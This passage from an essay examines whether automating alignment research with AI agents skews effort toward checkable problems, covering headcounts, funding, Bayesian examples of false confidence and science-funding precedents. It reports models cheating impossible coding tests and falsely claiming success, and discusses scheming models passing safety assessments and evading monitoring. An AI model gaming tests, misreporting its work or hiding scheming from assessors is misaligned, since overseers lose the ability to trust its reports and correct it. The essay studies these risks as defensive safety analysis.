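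MIRI's ten researchers account for the entire fall, and the list omits any who continued independently. New organisations mostly work in other areas. Those founded since 2023 had about 240 technical staff by September 2025, with roughly 100 in evaluations, 65 in interpretability and one in agent foundations. Half of the evaluators work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, so a good part of this growth reflects what governments wanted to know.

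These numbers are crude. The list uses each organisation's present size for every year it has existed and puts all its people in one category, so all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, objected that it had about 18 full-time technical staff rather than the 10 listed, a difference as large as the list's total for agent foundations.

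The number of salaried positions in agent foundations probably fell along with its share. Theory as a whole may be growing in absolute terms, though its share could still fall if experimental work grows faster. Resolution's founders are aiming for 40 to 80 staff within two years, and even 40 would be more than twice the 18 people in the 2023 list. They also report that two other theory groups, the Alignment Research Center and Simplex, are expanding. Nobody has counted hard-to-check work as a category, because it is spread across theory, evaluations, oversight and interpretability.

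### Where the money goes

Funding figures are rarely divided by research area. According to a page on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has said it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding combined. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) used websites to classify the 89 organisations that another large funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommended that year. AI received $34 million, or 86%, but this single category could include both theorem proving and lobbying.

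*A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) compares funding with research output by direction and finds that the two rarely correspond. Interpretability had received only about $1 million in grants, but about 37 times as much scientific attention as that sum would predict. Governance had the opposite pattern, with more funding than its publications would predict. The most likely explanation for the interpretability gap is that AI companies and investors pay for most of that research, so it hardly appears in grant records.

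According to the same analysis, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, and investors put about $268 million into safety start-ups. Investors expect a return, which should favour work that customers can see working. This would push research towards checkable work even without AI agents.

### What insiders say

Resolution's founders believe that most safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets, most of which are purely empirical". They have some basis for the claim, since one of them, Geoffrey Irving, has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But they made it while explaining why donors should fund an alternative, and they gave no figures. They say that researchers who join a company to pursue something different find it hard to resist urgent work on the systems that will precede superintelligence, and they worry that researchers in their own organisation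 will feel the same pull.

At about the same time, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett published *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment* (2026). As exceptions, they named the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, probably Resolution and some scattered individuals. They wrote that most of the safety community works on things that help indirectly, such as evaluations, control, policy and making current models behave. They later called their title "unnecessarily provocative" and said they weren't judging whether this division of effort was a mistake.

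A reply counted "a few hundred people" doing direct alignment work. The two sides largely agreed about who was doing what, but differed over whether to include research on supervision, honesty and generalisation in current models. Their disagreement came down to Carlsmith's question of how far such work carries over to stronger systems. Someone who thinks it does would count hundreds of people working on the problem, rather than a few dozen.

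That reply accepted that incremental improvements had attracted much more investment than methods meant to work at any level of capability. It gave as one reason a growing interest in aligning slightly superhuman systems first and "building the plane as we fly it". It described the incremental work as valuable, but said that researchers, policymakers and the effective altruism community were underrating foundational work. This criticism is more persuasive because it doesn't dismiss other work.

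Others in the discussion offered explanations that don't involve AI labour. One thought theory was in a slump because companies had built very capable systems without understanding intelligence, which left theorists unsure where their ideas fitted. The first person to reply added that incremental work naturally looks more exciting as AI improves, because the problems it addresses get closer.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people at the company working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 within the year, as they gave up and left one by one. He linked the departures to OpenAI's growing focus on products.

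### What would show that AI caused a shift

A count from late 2026 would help, but an annual review can detect only large changes. Suppose another review sorted the same number of outputs in the same way. If each year's outputs were like a random sample, theory's share would have to fall from 8.4% to below about 5.6%, a drop of a third, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Reviewers seldom sort research into the same categories. Delaney and colleagues use 11 categories and Arb Research uses dozens. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* uses a language model to sort company publications into safety, capabilities or other by title alone, so it doesn't show how work is divided within safety. Automation can also introduce errors. One organisation found that the 2025 review had given its papers plausible titles that didn't exist.

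Outsiders can't see most of the companies' internal work. Delaney and colleagues note that companies may withhold safety research because it would help competitors or people trying to misuse a model, or just because writing a paper takes work. Outsiders also disagree about how many people do the work. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. The 2025 headcount is 85 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined, while Arb Research's guess for iterative alignment alone is over 500.

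A company could shift its alignment portfolio toward checkable work without reassigning anybody. Suppose it employs 50 people on checkable work and 10 on hard-to-check work, at $500,000 each, and then spends $30 million on AI agents and computing power, all for the checkable work. Checkable work stays at 83% of the total by headcount but rises to 92% by spending. Measuring by hours would give a third figure, because AI labour costs much less per hour. At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid for an agent, excluding GPUs, $4,000 would buy a thousand hours of AI labour, or about 16 hours from a researcher who costs $500,000 for a 2,000-hour year.

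The missing data are therefore quarterly figures for staff time, spending on AI models and computing power in each area of alignment research, going back to before late 2025 and including unpublished projects. Anthropic could probably produce something close to this, since its index of Claude's role in research already sorts tasks into detailed categories. If Anthropic added the resources each category of alignment work received, outsiders could see whether effort grew fastest where AI had taken over most of the work.

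Even that pattern might arise because managers automate their highest priorities first. A company could learn more by randomly choosing some alignment teams to get new agents a few months before the others, and recording which projects each team starts and drops. If the teams with agents abandoned hard-to-check questions more often than the teams still waiting, AI labour would be the likely cause. If they instead used the time they saved to take up more of those questions, that would be evidence against the second claim in the chain, at least at that company.

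## Whether results on checkable problems justify confidence about the rest

If progress on measurable questions also answered the hard ones, it would matter much less where alignment researchers put their effort. Some results do generalize to a limited extent. Chen and colleagues found that their agents' training methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen. Carlsmith's plan relies on a much larger extrapolation, from experiments on today's models to trust in more capable ones.

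Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving wrote *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* at the UK's AI Security Institute. They warn that false confidence could arise even if the AI agents don't sabotage the research. Irving later co-founded Resolution, so he has a stake in this argument, much as Carlsmith has in the opposite one.

### The overall safety assessment

In their account, alignment research has to end in an overall safety assessment, which estimates from all the evidence how likely a new AI system is to be scheming. The assessment might be a formal safety case, a risk report or one expert's judgement. The estimate has to be low before anyone releases the system, and it has to be calibrated, so that about one in a hundred systems given a 1% estimate is scheming.

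Under the plan they criticise, each generation of agents helps to assess the next. If each assessment had a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming system, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten generations would be about 40%. A wrongly cleared system would then help to assess its successor.

Bowkis and colleagues think people are bad at two kinds of judgement that an assessment requires. The most direct test of a powerful AI is too dangerous to run, so people have to judge how much honesty tests and other proxies reveal about it. They also have to combine many such results, allowing for whatever the results have in common.

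The assessment also depends on how people divide effort among research directions, a decision the paper also counts as hard to supervise. If they misjudge which questions matter, the assessment will contain much evidence on some questions and almost none on others, and more results on the popular questions won't reveal the gap.

At first, people would make most of these judgements, and agents would make only the small ones involved in running experiments. Later, agents might invent the measures themselves, and a flaw in one measure would affect every study that tried to improve results on it.

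### Why reviewers may miss an AI's mistakes

People make mistakes in research too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why those in AI research would be harder to catch.

The most persuasive argument against trusting AI on problems we can't check resembles Wentworth's point that training on people's ratings can leave in place the mistakes raters miss. Human authors also write to please reviewers, but reviews don't directly modify them the way training modifies a model.

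Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. This seems a smaller problem in the long run, because once someone has found such a mistake, reviewers can learn to look for it.

Agents also share weights, training methods and data, so their mistakes are likely to coincide. Pfau was the reader who pressed Leike on this point in the exchange about thousands of copies of one model.

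Pfau also expects errors of judgement to become more common. Models can now learn from a great deal of human work, such as mathematicians' explanations of their proofs. Once models work beyond human ability, they will have less to imitate, and developers will rely more on which answers people prefer. Leike replied that an AI researcher of human ability doesn't need to go far beyond human examples, and that a company can collect those examples from its own staff. That is a good answer for the first automated researchers, but it relies on them to supervise their successors.

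The other two reasons are volume and difficulty. Agents can produce so many studies that reviewers have to rush, and nobody can trace all the connections between them. A solution for superintelligence may also depend on ideas that people can't follow at all.

Some of this already happens in a mild form. On coding tasks designed to have no honest solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. People can catch most such cases today. Stronger models have since replaced both, and because the tasks were impossible by design, these rates don't show how often ordinary research goes wrong.

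### Learning from mistakes

Science has usually survived bad judgement by correcting it later. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Correction works less well where hypotheses are hard to test, as in parts of psychology. In alignment, researchers might discover a mistaken assessment through a catastrophe. An overoptimistic assessment would also bring deployment forward, and Dai fears that progress on visible problems will do the same.

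Charlie Griffin contrasts alignment with capabilities research in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for his colleagues at the institute. A company that wants an AI to make money can test it by having it trade pretend money, then real money, and finally try to raise the value of a whole business. Each test is more direct and riskier than the last, but even a reckless company would probably survive a few failures. The equivalent final test for alignment is to release a superintelligence and see whether it is misaligned.

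Griffin thinks much depends on how smoothly AI improves. A commenter on the note pointed out that progress has been rapid but continuous, with ever shorter gaps between models. If that lasts, a bad assessment might first fail on a model too weak to do much harm. This is reassuring about problems that grow gradually, but much less so about a model that behaves well until it is strong enough to succeed at misbehaving, because weaker models before it may have had no reason to try.

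### Ten reassuring papers

Even correct studies can lead to a wrong overall assessment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming and that all rely on the same theory of how models behave. The figures below are invented, since Bowkis and colleagues give none.

Start with even odds that the model is scheming. Each paper has a 0.8 chance of reporting a reassuring result if the model isn't scheming and a 0.4 chance if it is. All ten are reassuring. If the papers are independent, the calculation is:

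- chance of ten reassuring papers if the model isn't scheming: 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107
- chance of ten reassuring papers if it is: 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001
- chance that it is scheming: 0.0001 ÷ (0.107 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose there was a 10% chance from the start that the shared theory is false, in which case all ten papers would be reassuring whatever the truth:

- if the model isn't scheming: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.107 ≈ 0.197
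- if it is: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.100
- chance that it is scheming: 0.100 ÷ (0.197 + 0.100) ≈ 34%

A modest doubt about one assumption raises the estimated chance of scheming more than 300-fold, and further reassuring papers raise it more. After twenty reassuring papers and no worrying ones, it would be 48%. Even a safe model should produce about two worrying papers in ten, so an unbroken run suggests that the papers can't detect anything. If eight papers were reassuring and two were worrying, the chance of scheming would be only about 3%, because the worrying results would show that the method can find problems.

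Real methods rarely fail so completely that they always give reassuring results, so the effect would usually be weaker. Researchers can also test the shared assumption. If testing reduced the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, ten reassuring papers would leave an 8% chance of scheming.

Researchers can test only the assumptions they have noticed. A reader of the paper compared this problem to the models that banks used to price mortgage investments before 2008. Analysts had estimated the correlation between defaults from years in which house prices only rose, and the estimates failed together when prices fell. Alignment evidence could fail in the same way if a new model learned to manipulate its own training, because that would undermine every study that had assumed it couldn't.

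### Training agents to judge better

Better judgement from the agents would solve much of this. Developers can't get it just by rewarding answers that people approve of, because approval is unreliable on these questions. Bowkis and colleagues examine two alternatives.

In the first approach, developers train agents on easier tasks and rely on generalisation, where the skill carries over to harder ones. For example, a company might want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. It could train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because it can check those predictions against the actual results. But if those tests miss some kinds of dishonesty, the agent will become good at predicting the results of tests with that flaw.

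Models have become good at some fuzzy tasks that have no formal score, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues find little reassurance in this, because people can recognise good writing and train models on that judgement. To know whether a skill had carried over to a task that people judge badly, researchers would need a theory that reliably predicts generalisation, or a better way to judge the task.

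Scalable oversight is meant to help people assess work they can't reliably check on their own, often by having AI break a hard question into parts that people can evaluate. But some parts remain matters of judgement, such as how far results from a deliberately flawed model apply to a different one. Breaking up the question still helps if each part is easier than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment.

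The other difficulty is combining the answers. In a debate, a judge can reject a logical argument after finding one false step, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities. Suppose a system is safe only if four things are all true, and judges correctly give each a 90% chance. The chance that all four are true is 66% if they are independent, but it could be anywhere from 60% to 90% depending on how they are related. The judges could therefore answer every part correctly and still not know whether to release the system.

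### Distrust and variety as safeguards

People also share blind spots, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that an assessment would contain errors whether people or AIs did the research. A fair test would compare AI research with what people could produce alone in the time available, which might be a much less thorough assessment.

Another commenter thought the paper exaggerated the danger of false confidence. People who know that AI research is sloppy will give it less weight, so millions of AI papers might change their minds only as much as thousands of human ones. The main harm would then be lost productivity.

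I think this is right about how sensible reviewers treat a single paper, but a large number of papers can still create false confidence. In the example, each reassuring paper doubled the odds that the model was safe. If sceptical assessors let each one raise the odds by only a fifth, ten papers would leave a 14% chance of scheming, but fifty would leave about 0.01%. Discounting each paper separately can't protect against a fault that all the papers share, so assessors have to discount the collection as a whole.

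Varied methods offer better protection. If the ten papers relied on two unrelated theories, five on each, and each theory had a 10% chance of being false, the chance of scheming would be 7% instead of 34%. With five unrelated theories, it would be 0.6%. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike already bases his confidence in Anthropic's recent models on automated audits, fixed tests, users' impressions and measurements inside the model. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could pass both the audits and the fixed tests, but the internal measurements might still expose it.

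Using varied models seems to help less. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge simple claims, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72, and counted how often both accepted the same false claim. With one method of reading the models' internal states, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced shared mistakes only from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%. With another method, shared mistakes rose slightly.

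The reason is in the formula for how often both models are wrong, where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models are each wrong 20% of the time, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving one model's error rate reduces them to 6.3%. So a more accurate reviewer reduces shared errors more than one from a different company does, at least with differences of this size.

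Larger groups of models have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but those that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Models' errors may also become less varied, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more similar errors.

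The figure from forecasting is starker but less reliable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Under a standard formula, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more like them would never raise the total above 1.3. But surprising events make all forecasters wrong in the same direction, and the human range comes from other research, so the comparison may exaggerate how alike the models are.

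These tests all used questions with known answers, and nobody has measured the correlation for judgements about alignment research. How people combine the models' views matters too. In later experiments, Pfau found that a method resembling debate, in which AI critics attack an answer and others defend it, did about 20 percentage points better than majority voting.

Safeguards that look independent can also fail together. A company might hope that its monitoring will contain a scheming model if its training produces one. Fabien Roger, who works on empirical AI safety, points out that a scheming model would suggest that the company had misunderstood something important, or that the model was more subtle than expected. In either case, the monitoring would probably be weaker than the company had thought.

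### Tests with known answers

Bowkis and colleagues propose to study these problems on stand-in tasks whose answers researchers already know, as in Carlsmith's string theory experiment. Some tasks would come from finished research projects too recent for the agents to have seen in training. Researchers could give an agent the notes and code from the middle of such a project and compare what it does next with what people did. They could also have non-experts try to reproduce finished results with agents' help, to see which ways of organising the work catch the most errors.

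Another proposal is to have one agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent then tries to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and the accuracy of its predictions gives the first agent a clear score. People could read the condensed version properly and would have fewer correlations to trace. But the score rewards studies that reproduce the original conclusions, so a mistake that runs through the whole literature would probably survive.

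They also want to know whether agents can predict sets of correlated events, which would test how well the agents combine related evidence. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) ran a simple test of this skill. They gave models six reports about a hidden fact, three from each of two sources, and stated how closely the reports from one source depended on each other. In some trials they also told the models to count each source only once, a common remedy for double counting. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction almost perfectly, and their answers got worse.

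The remedy went too far because related evidence still has some value. In that test, three agreeing reports from one source counted as three independent reports when their errors were unrelated, as 1.7 when the correlation was 0.3, and as one when they were copies. An assessor who counted every group of related papers as one paper would therefore discard useful evidence. Shao and colleagues could calculate how much to discount the reports because they had set the correlation, but someone assessing a new AI system has to estimate it.

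The most demanding proposal is a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. The errors the second team misses would show which kinds of review fail, and how often. But each hidden error would be one that a person or current model could think of, so finding most of them would be weak evidence that reviewers could catch errors in research by a system more capable than both teams.

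Companies could be more open about this limit. Roger suggests that their risk reports should spend less space on detailed analysis of each safeguard, like that done for nuclear power plants, and more on how much real-world feedback the company will get before it is too late to correct its assumptions. For example, a report could list the assumptions that most of its evidence depends on and state what the company would expect to observe before the next release if each were false.

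## Funding and institutions for work that is hard to check

Irving's alignment theory nonprofit Resolution, which launched as Sequent, has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving to do the research he thinks AI companies neglect. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that the same funder supported about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

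### Resolution's portfolio

At its launch, Resolution argued that AI companies mostly react to bad behaviour, with methods that work but give little insight into when they will fail. Its founders want reasons to expect good behaviour before anyone trains a superintelligence. Some of those reasons might come from a better science of how neural networks learn, and others from asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method's chance of producing unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably small with enough training and data. The founders hope to prove such guarantees under simplifying assumptions, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. They don't expect to prove them for real neural networks.

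In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Irving listed six initial research areas: learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory (the study of how much computation problems require), personas, agent foundations and philosophy. A handful of research directors will report to him and choose their own questions and staff.

The founders accept that any of these bets could fail. If each of the six had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 47%. But the bets share some risks, since superintelligence could arrive before any theory is useful. If there were only a 30% chance that theory could help in time, and each bet had an independent one-in-three chance in that case, each would still have a 10% chance overall. The chance of at least one success, however, would fall to 27%.

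The founders decided against joining an AI company, although a company could have given them models, security and knowledge of how it trains its systems. They wanted to be free to warn others if they found only obstacles, and to avoid being drawn into urgent work on current models. Irving thinks companies do hardly any theory because their researchers have learned to trust experiments after decades of successful ones.

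Resolution will receive $52 million of Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant only if its hiring and computing needs justify it. Neither condition requires published results, so the grant avoids the distortion in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where rewards for measured work draw effort away from unmeasured work. However, a team that runs thousands of AI agents can show a need for computing power more easily than a philosopher can. Coefficient Giving is the only funder so far, so all the directors depend on one organisation's judgement.

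### Why checkable theory attracts the money

The founders defend their focus on theory partly by saying it has "more sources of ground truth than empirical metric climbing". Software can check a proof, so Irving thinks theory may be easier to automate than experiments. In the launch announcement, the founders wrote that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". The ability to check proofs with software is a good reason to give theorists AI labour, but it could create a new streetlight effect, in which money meant for neglected questions goes to the ones a proof checker can help with.

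Irving's example shows where proofs stop helping. At OpenAI, he hired Beth Barnes, who ran experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes found and fixed several ways for a dishonest debater to win, but she could not fix one, in which the dishonest debater made a false argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw. The honest debater could only say that there was probably a mistake, and the judge had no reason to believe it. Irving says nobody has a good solution, and that the same problem could affect any method in which AI systems help to supervise themselves.

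Even if a theorist proved that a new form of debate avoids this problem, someone would still have to argue that the theorem applies to superintelligent debaters. The founders acknowledge that their theories will be simplified, that experiments could always add to the confidence a proof gives, and that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

Irving's answer is to have AI propose conjectures, prove them, look for counterexamples and run numerical experiments, while people "play in definition space". The small model supports this division of labour when experiments can't replace judgement, because leaving the proofs to AI would let people spend more time on the part that no software can check. Resolution could therefore spend nearly all its computing budget on theorems without neglecting harder questions. Outsiders would learn more from how its staff spend their time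 than from that budget, and from whether a researcher who improves a definition but proves nothing gets as much credit as one who proves a theorem.

### The UK's Alignment Project

Before founding Resolution, several of its researchers ran the Alignment Project, a fund at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In its 2025 call for applications, AISI wrote that it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community underrates.

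The fund began with £15 million and grew to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each. Most rejections therefore came in the first round, when applicants had 500 words to describe the problem and their solution. Shortlisted applicants developed their proposals with a researcher assigned by the institute, and a separate panel then judged the proposals.

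The winners work in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying what rules and incentives should apply to AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what a model will learn.

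The fund reached beyond the usual alignment researchers, but its rules still favour work with visible results. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks for originality, but also for "clear, tangible outputs" and a plan with defined outcomes. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after a report on milestones. These rules are understandable for public money, but someone who wants to spend a year finding out whether a common definition of deception makes sense can't easily predict what they will have finished after four months.

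UK AISI had planned to open a second round in summer 2026. *The Alignment Project* now says the institute is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. This may be partly because staff left for Resolution. Researchers considering a move into a neglected area have to consider whether funding for that area will continue after their first grant.

### Wentworth's separate community

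Wentworth would start with recruitment. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he argues that student clubs in the effective altruism movement have supplied most newcomers, and that typical science undergraduates don't know enough to get started on the hardest problems. He wants people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. He doesn't care about the degree, and has only a bachelor's himself. But he has tried to train people, and doubts that anything can replace years of technical study.

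He thinks these recruits should form a community mostly separate from the current field, with its own venues, so that they admire progress on hard problems instead of learning to value easy results. He saw an early sign of this at ILIAD, an alignment theory conference where many attendees seemed to have ideas for attacking the core problems.

His evidence is mostly personal experience. People who choose to attend a conference on alignment theory are likely to have ideas about it, so their performance doesn't show how physicists in general would do. A separate community could also protect a mistaken approach from the people best placed to criticise it. Irving's more modest reason to recruit outsiders is that so few strong researchers have worked on alignment theory that simple ideas may remain undiscovered. For example, he thinks a good mathematical description of a superintelligence's reasoning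 shortcuts might take only six months or a year to find.

Funders have followed Wentworth's proposal to recruit newcomers more than his proposal to keep them separate from established alignment researchers. Resolution is hiring mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists, and the Alignment Project funded experts from many fields, but both connect newcomers with established researchers. Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, and its founders admit that this could leave fewer opportunities for the next generation.

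### Directing AI labour at conceptual questions

Another approach is to deliberately give AI the conceptual work instead of waiting until that work becomes easy to automate. Dai has long wanted AI systems to become better at philosophy relative to their other abilities. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, he suggests that AI advisers might recognise problems that human leaders can't see. He thinks few people work on AI's philosophical competence because its importance is hard to see.

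A commenter doubted that developers could improve AI's philosophical ability separately from its other abilities, because philosophy depends on general skills such as reasoning precisely and noticing confusion. Training those skills would probably make AI better at capabilities research too. It could still be worthwhile if it improved AI's weak judgement much more than its already strong programming.

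Dai's idea and Carlsmith's proposed experiments with string theory and planted philosophical mistakes are still mostly suggestions, though researchers have built some of the tools needed to carry them out. Cooper and colleagues' benchmarks can measure whether a model is getting better at judging arguments, at least until developers start training on them. Resolution plans to collect examples of its experts' research decisions so that models can learn from them.

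A company could also reserve a fixed share of its computing power for conceptual work. The nearest precedent is a promise OpenAI made when it set up its Superalignment team. It said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to superintelligence alignment in general, including experiments. People familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI never delivered that share.

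Even if a company kept a promise to reserve computing power for conceptual questions, it would also need to reserve much more money for people to judge the answers, unless AI could reliably discard most of the bad ones. Chen and colleagues paid $4 an hour for an agent, excluding GPUs. At that rate, $1 million would buy 250,000 hours of AI labour. If every ten hours produced an argument that took a researcher one hour to assess, assessing them all would take more than twelve years of full-time work and cost $3.75 million at $150 an hour.

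### Patient funding in the life sciences

These efforts are too new to judge by their results, but funders in biology have been protecting risky work for decades. In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail. They funded Capecchi but advised him to drop the third project. He spent nearly all his effort on it anyway, had strong evidence within four years, and later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. He has pointed out that his funding would have ended if the evidence had taken longer.

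*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tested whether more patient funding leads to more discoveries by studying scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private US organisation that "urges its researchers to take risks". The institute appoints scientists for five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change projects whenever they like. If it doesn't renew a scientist, it continues funding for two more years so that the laboratory doesn't have to close. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years and paid for a specific project with results defined in advance.

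The comparison group was made up of NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The economists gave more weight to those who most resembled the Hughes scientists, then compared how each group's work changed over time. The sample was small. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Make better science less limits longer time* (2009) reports 73 Hughes scientists, appointed from 1993 to 1995 and followed until 2006.

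Hughes funding raised the number of papers scientists published by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The Hughes scientists also published 35% more "flops", papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier work, but flops made up about the same share of their work as before because their total output rose by a similar amount. Azoulay and colleagues see the additional flops as a sign that the scientists took more risks, but the scientists' choice of topics is better evidence of exploration. Their papers had more novel keywords, their keywords changed more after the appointment, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

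The institute didn't choose its scientists by lottery, so it may have spotted promise that the economists couldn't measure. Its support could also have brought more money, prestige and talented students. The study is good evidence that the institute's support as a whole helps people who are already very successful, but weaker evidence that patience alone does.

In the economic theory behind the study, scientists explore most when the funder both tolerates early failure and rewards later success. The Hughes institute roughly does this, since its scientists' first review is lenient and their second depends much more on results. This works in biology because reviewers can usually recognise a breakthrough even when they couldn't predict it. The NIH reviewers who had advised against Capecchi's project wrote four years later that they were glad he had ignored them. But someone with a correct theory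 of how superintelligent systems will behave may have nothing as convincing to show after five or even ten years.

### Paying for work on neglected genes

The NIH has also tried to protect a neglected topic rather than a group of scientists. In 2014 it made the first awards in a programme called Illuminating the Druggable Genome, to encourage work on the many little-studied genes described earlier. The programme concentrated on three families of proteins that drugs can often target, according to NCATS's *Illuminating the Druggable Genome (IDG)*.

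Members of the programme explained its reasoning in *Far away from the lamppost* (Oprea, Jan and colleagues, 2018), a reply to the study by Stoeger and colleagues. They described a "catch 22" in which funders want evidence that a hypothesis is promising, but nobody can collect that evidence for an unstudied gene without funding. The programme tried to break this cycle by gathering what was known about every human protein, developing tools and data for the obscure ones, and funding small pilot projects. Alignment researchers face a similar problem when funders ask for defined outcomes, because it is hard to define outcomes for a question that nobody has made precise.

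The programme clearly produced useful resources, but it is much less clear that it changed what biologists study. NIH's final report (2024) noted more interest in the neglected protein families, but said much of the pilot grants' impact was "not yet felt". *Functional unknomics* (2023) reported that research still concentrated on genes whose function was already known. That doesn't show the programme failed, since it covered only some genes and nobody knows what would have happened without it. Oprea and colleagues complained that such programmes were producing data and tools faster than researchers could find out about them.

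For alignment, this suggests that publishing a list of neglected questions, or building tools for them, may not attract many people even after ten years. Paying researchers directly to work on these questions should draw people in faster, but it costs more if the questions turn out to be dead ends.

### When protected work never succeeds

The main objection to this funding is that people who don't have to show results may never produce any. MIRI supported agent foundations for about a decade before giving up on it, and it is still hard to say whether the approach was wrong or needed more time.

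A lack of results is only weak evidence against an approach when even sound approaches rarely produce them. Suppose an approach has a 20% chance of being sound, and a sound approach has a 15% chance each year of producing a result that everyone recognises. After two years without such a result, the chance that the approach is sound is still 15%. After five years it is 10%, and after ten it is 5%. A funder would therefore learn very little from a review after two years, but a funder who never reviewed the work would eventually be paying for something that almost certainly doesn't work.

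Funding for a fixed term of about five years, followed by time to find other support, is a sensible compromise in biology, but it may be too long for alignment. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years, so a funder who waited five years before trying a different approach might never get to try it. This is a reason to fund several approaches at once. Irving wouldn't put everything into the most promising one even if time looked very short, because extra spending on one area has diminishing returns and people will probably still disagree about the timing a week before superintelligence arrives.

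Outside critics can help funders decide which research to renew. The Hughes institute uses a panel of eminent scientists it doesn't fund, and asks each candidate for only five papers, so a long list of minor results doesn't help. In alignment, critics would often disagree about whether a theory is right, but they could more easily agree on whether the researcher has answered the strongest objection to it and whether the researcher has said what would persuade them to stop pursuing it. A funder should choose some critics who reject the whole approach but not let them veto renewal, since unpopular work would otherwise lose its protection.

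Funders can also reward researchers for showing that an approach fails. Irving wants Resolution to celebrate obstacles as much as solutions, as theorists in other fields do. In complexity theory, three of the best-known results show why whole families of methods can't settle whether P equals NP, the field's most famous open question. Barnes's unbeatable false argument was a similar discovery, because researchers learned from it what any better form of debate would have to overcome. A clear obstacle might also help researchers persuade company leaders that a problem is unsolved, as Dai asks them to do.

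Rewarding researchers for showing that a method fails works best when they can do so with a proof or an experiment, so it too favours checkable work. Researchers could also collect easy credit by refuting ideas nobody was relying on. Funders could discourage that by paying the most for finding obstacles to methods that AI companies plan to use.
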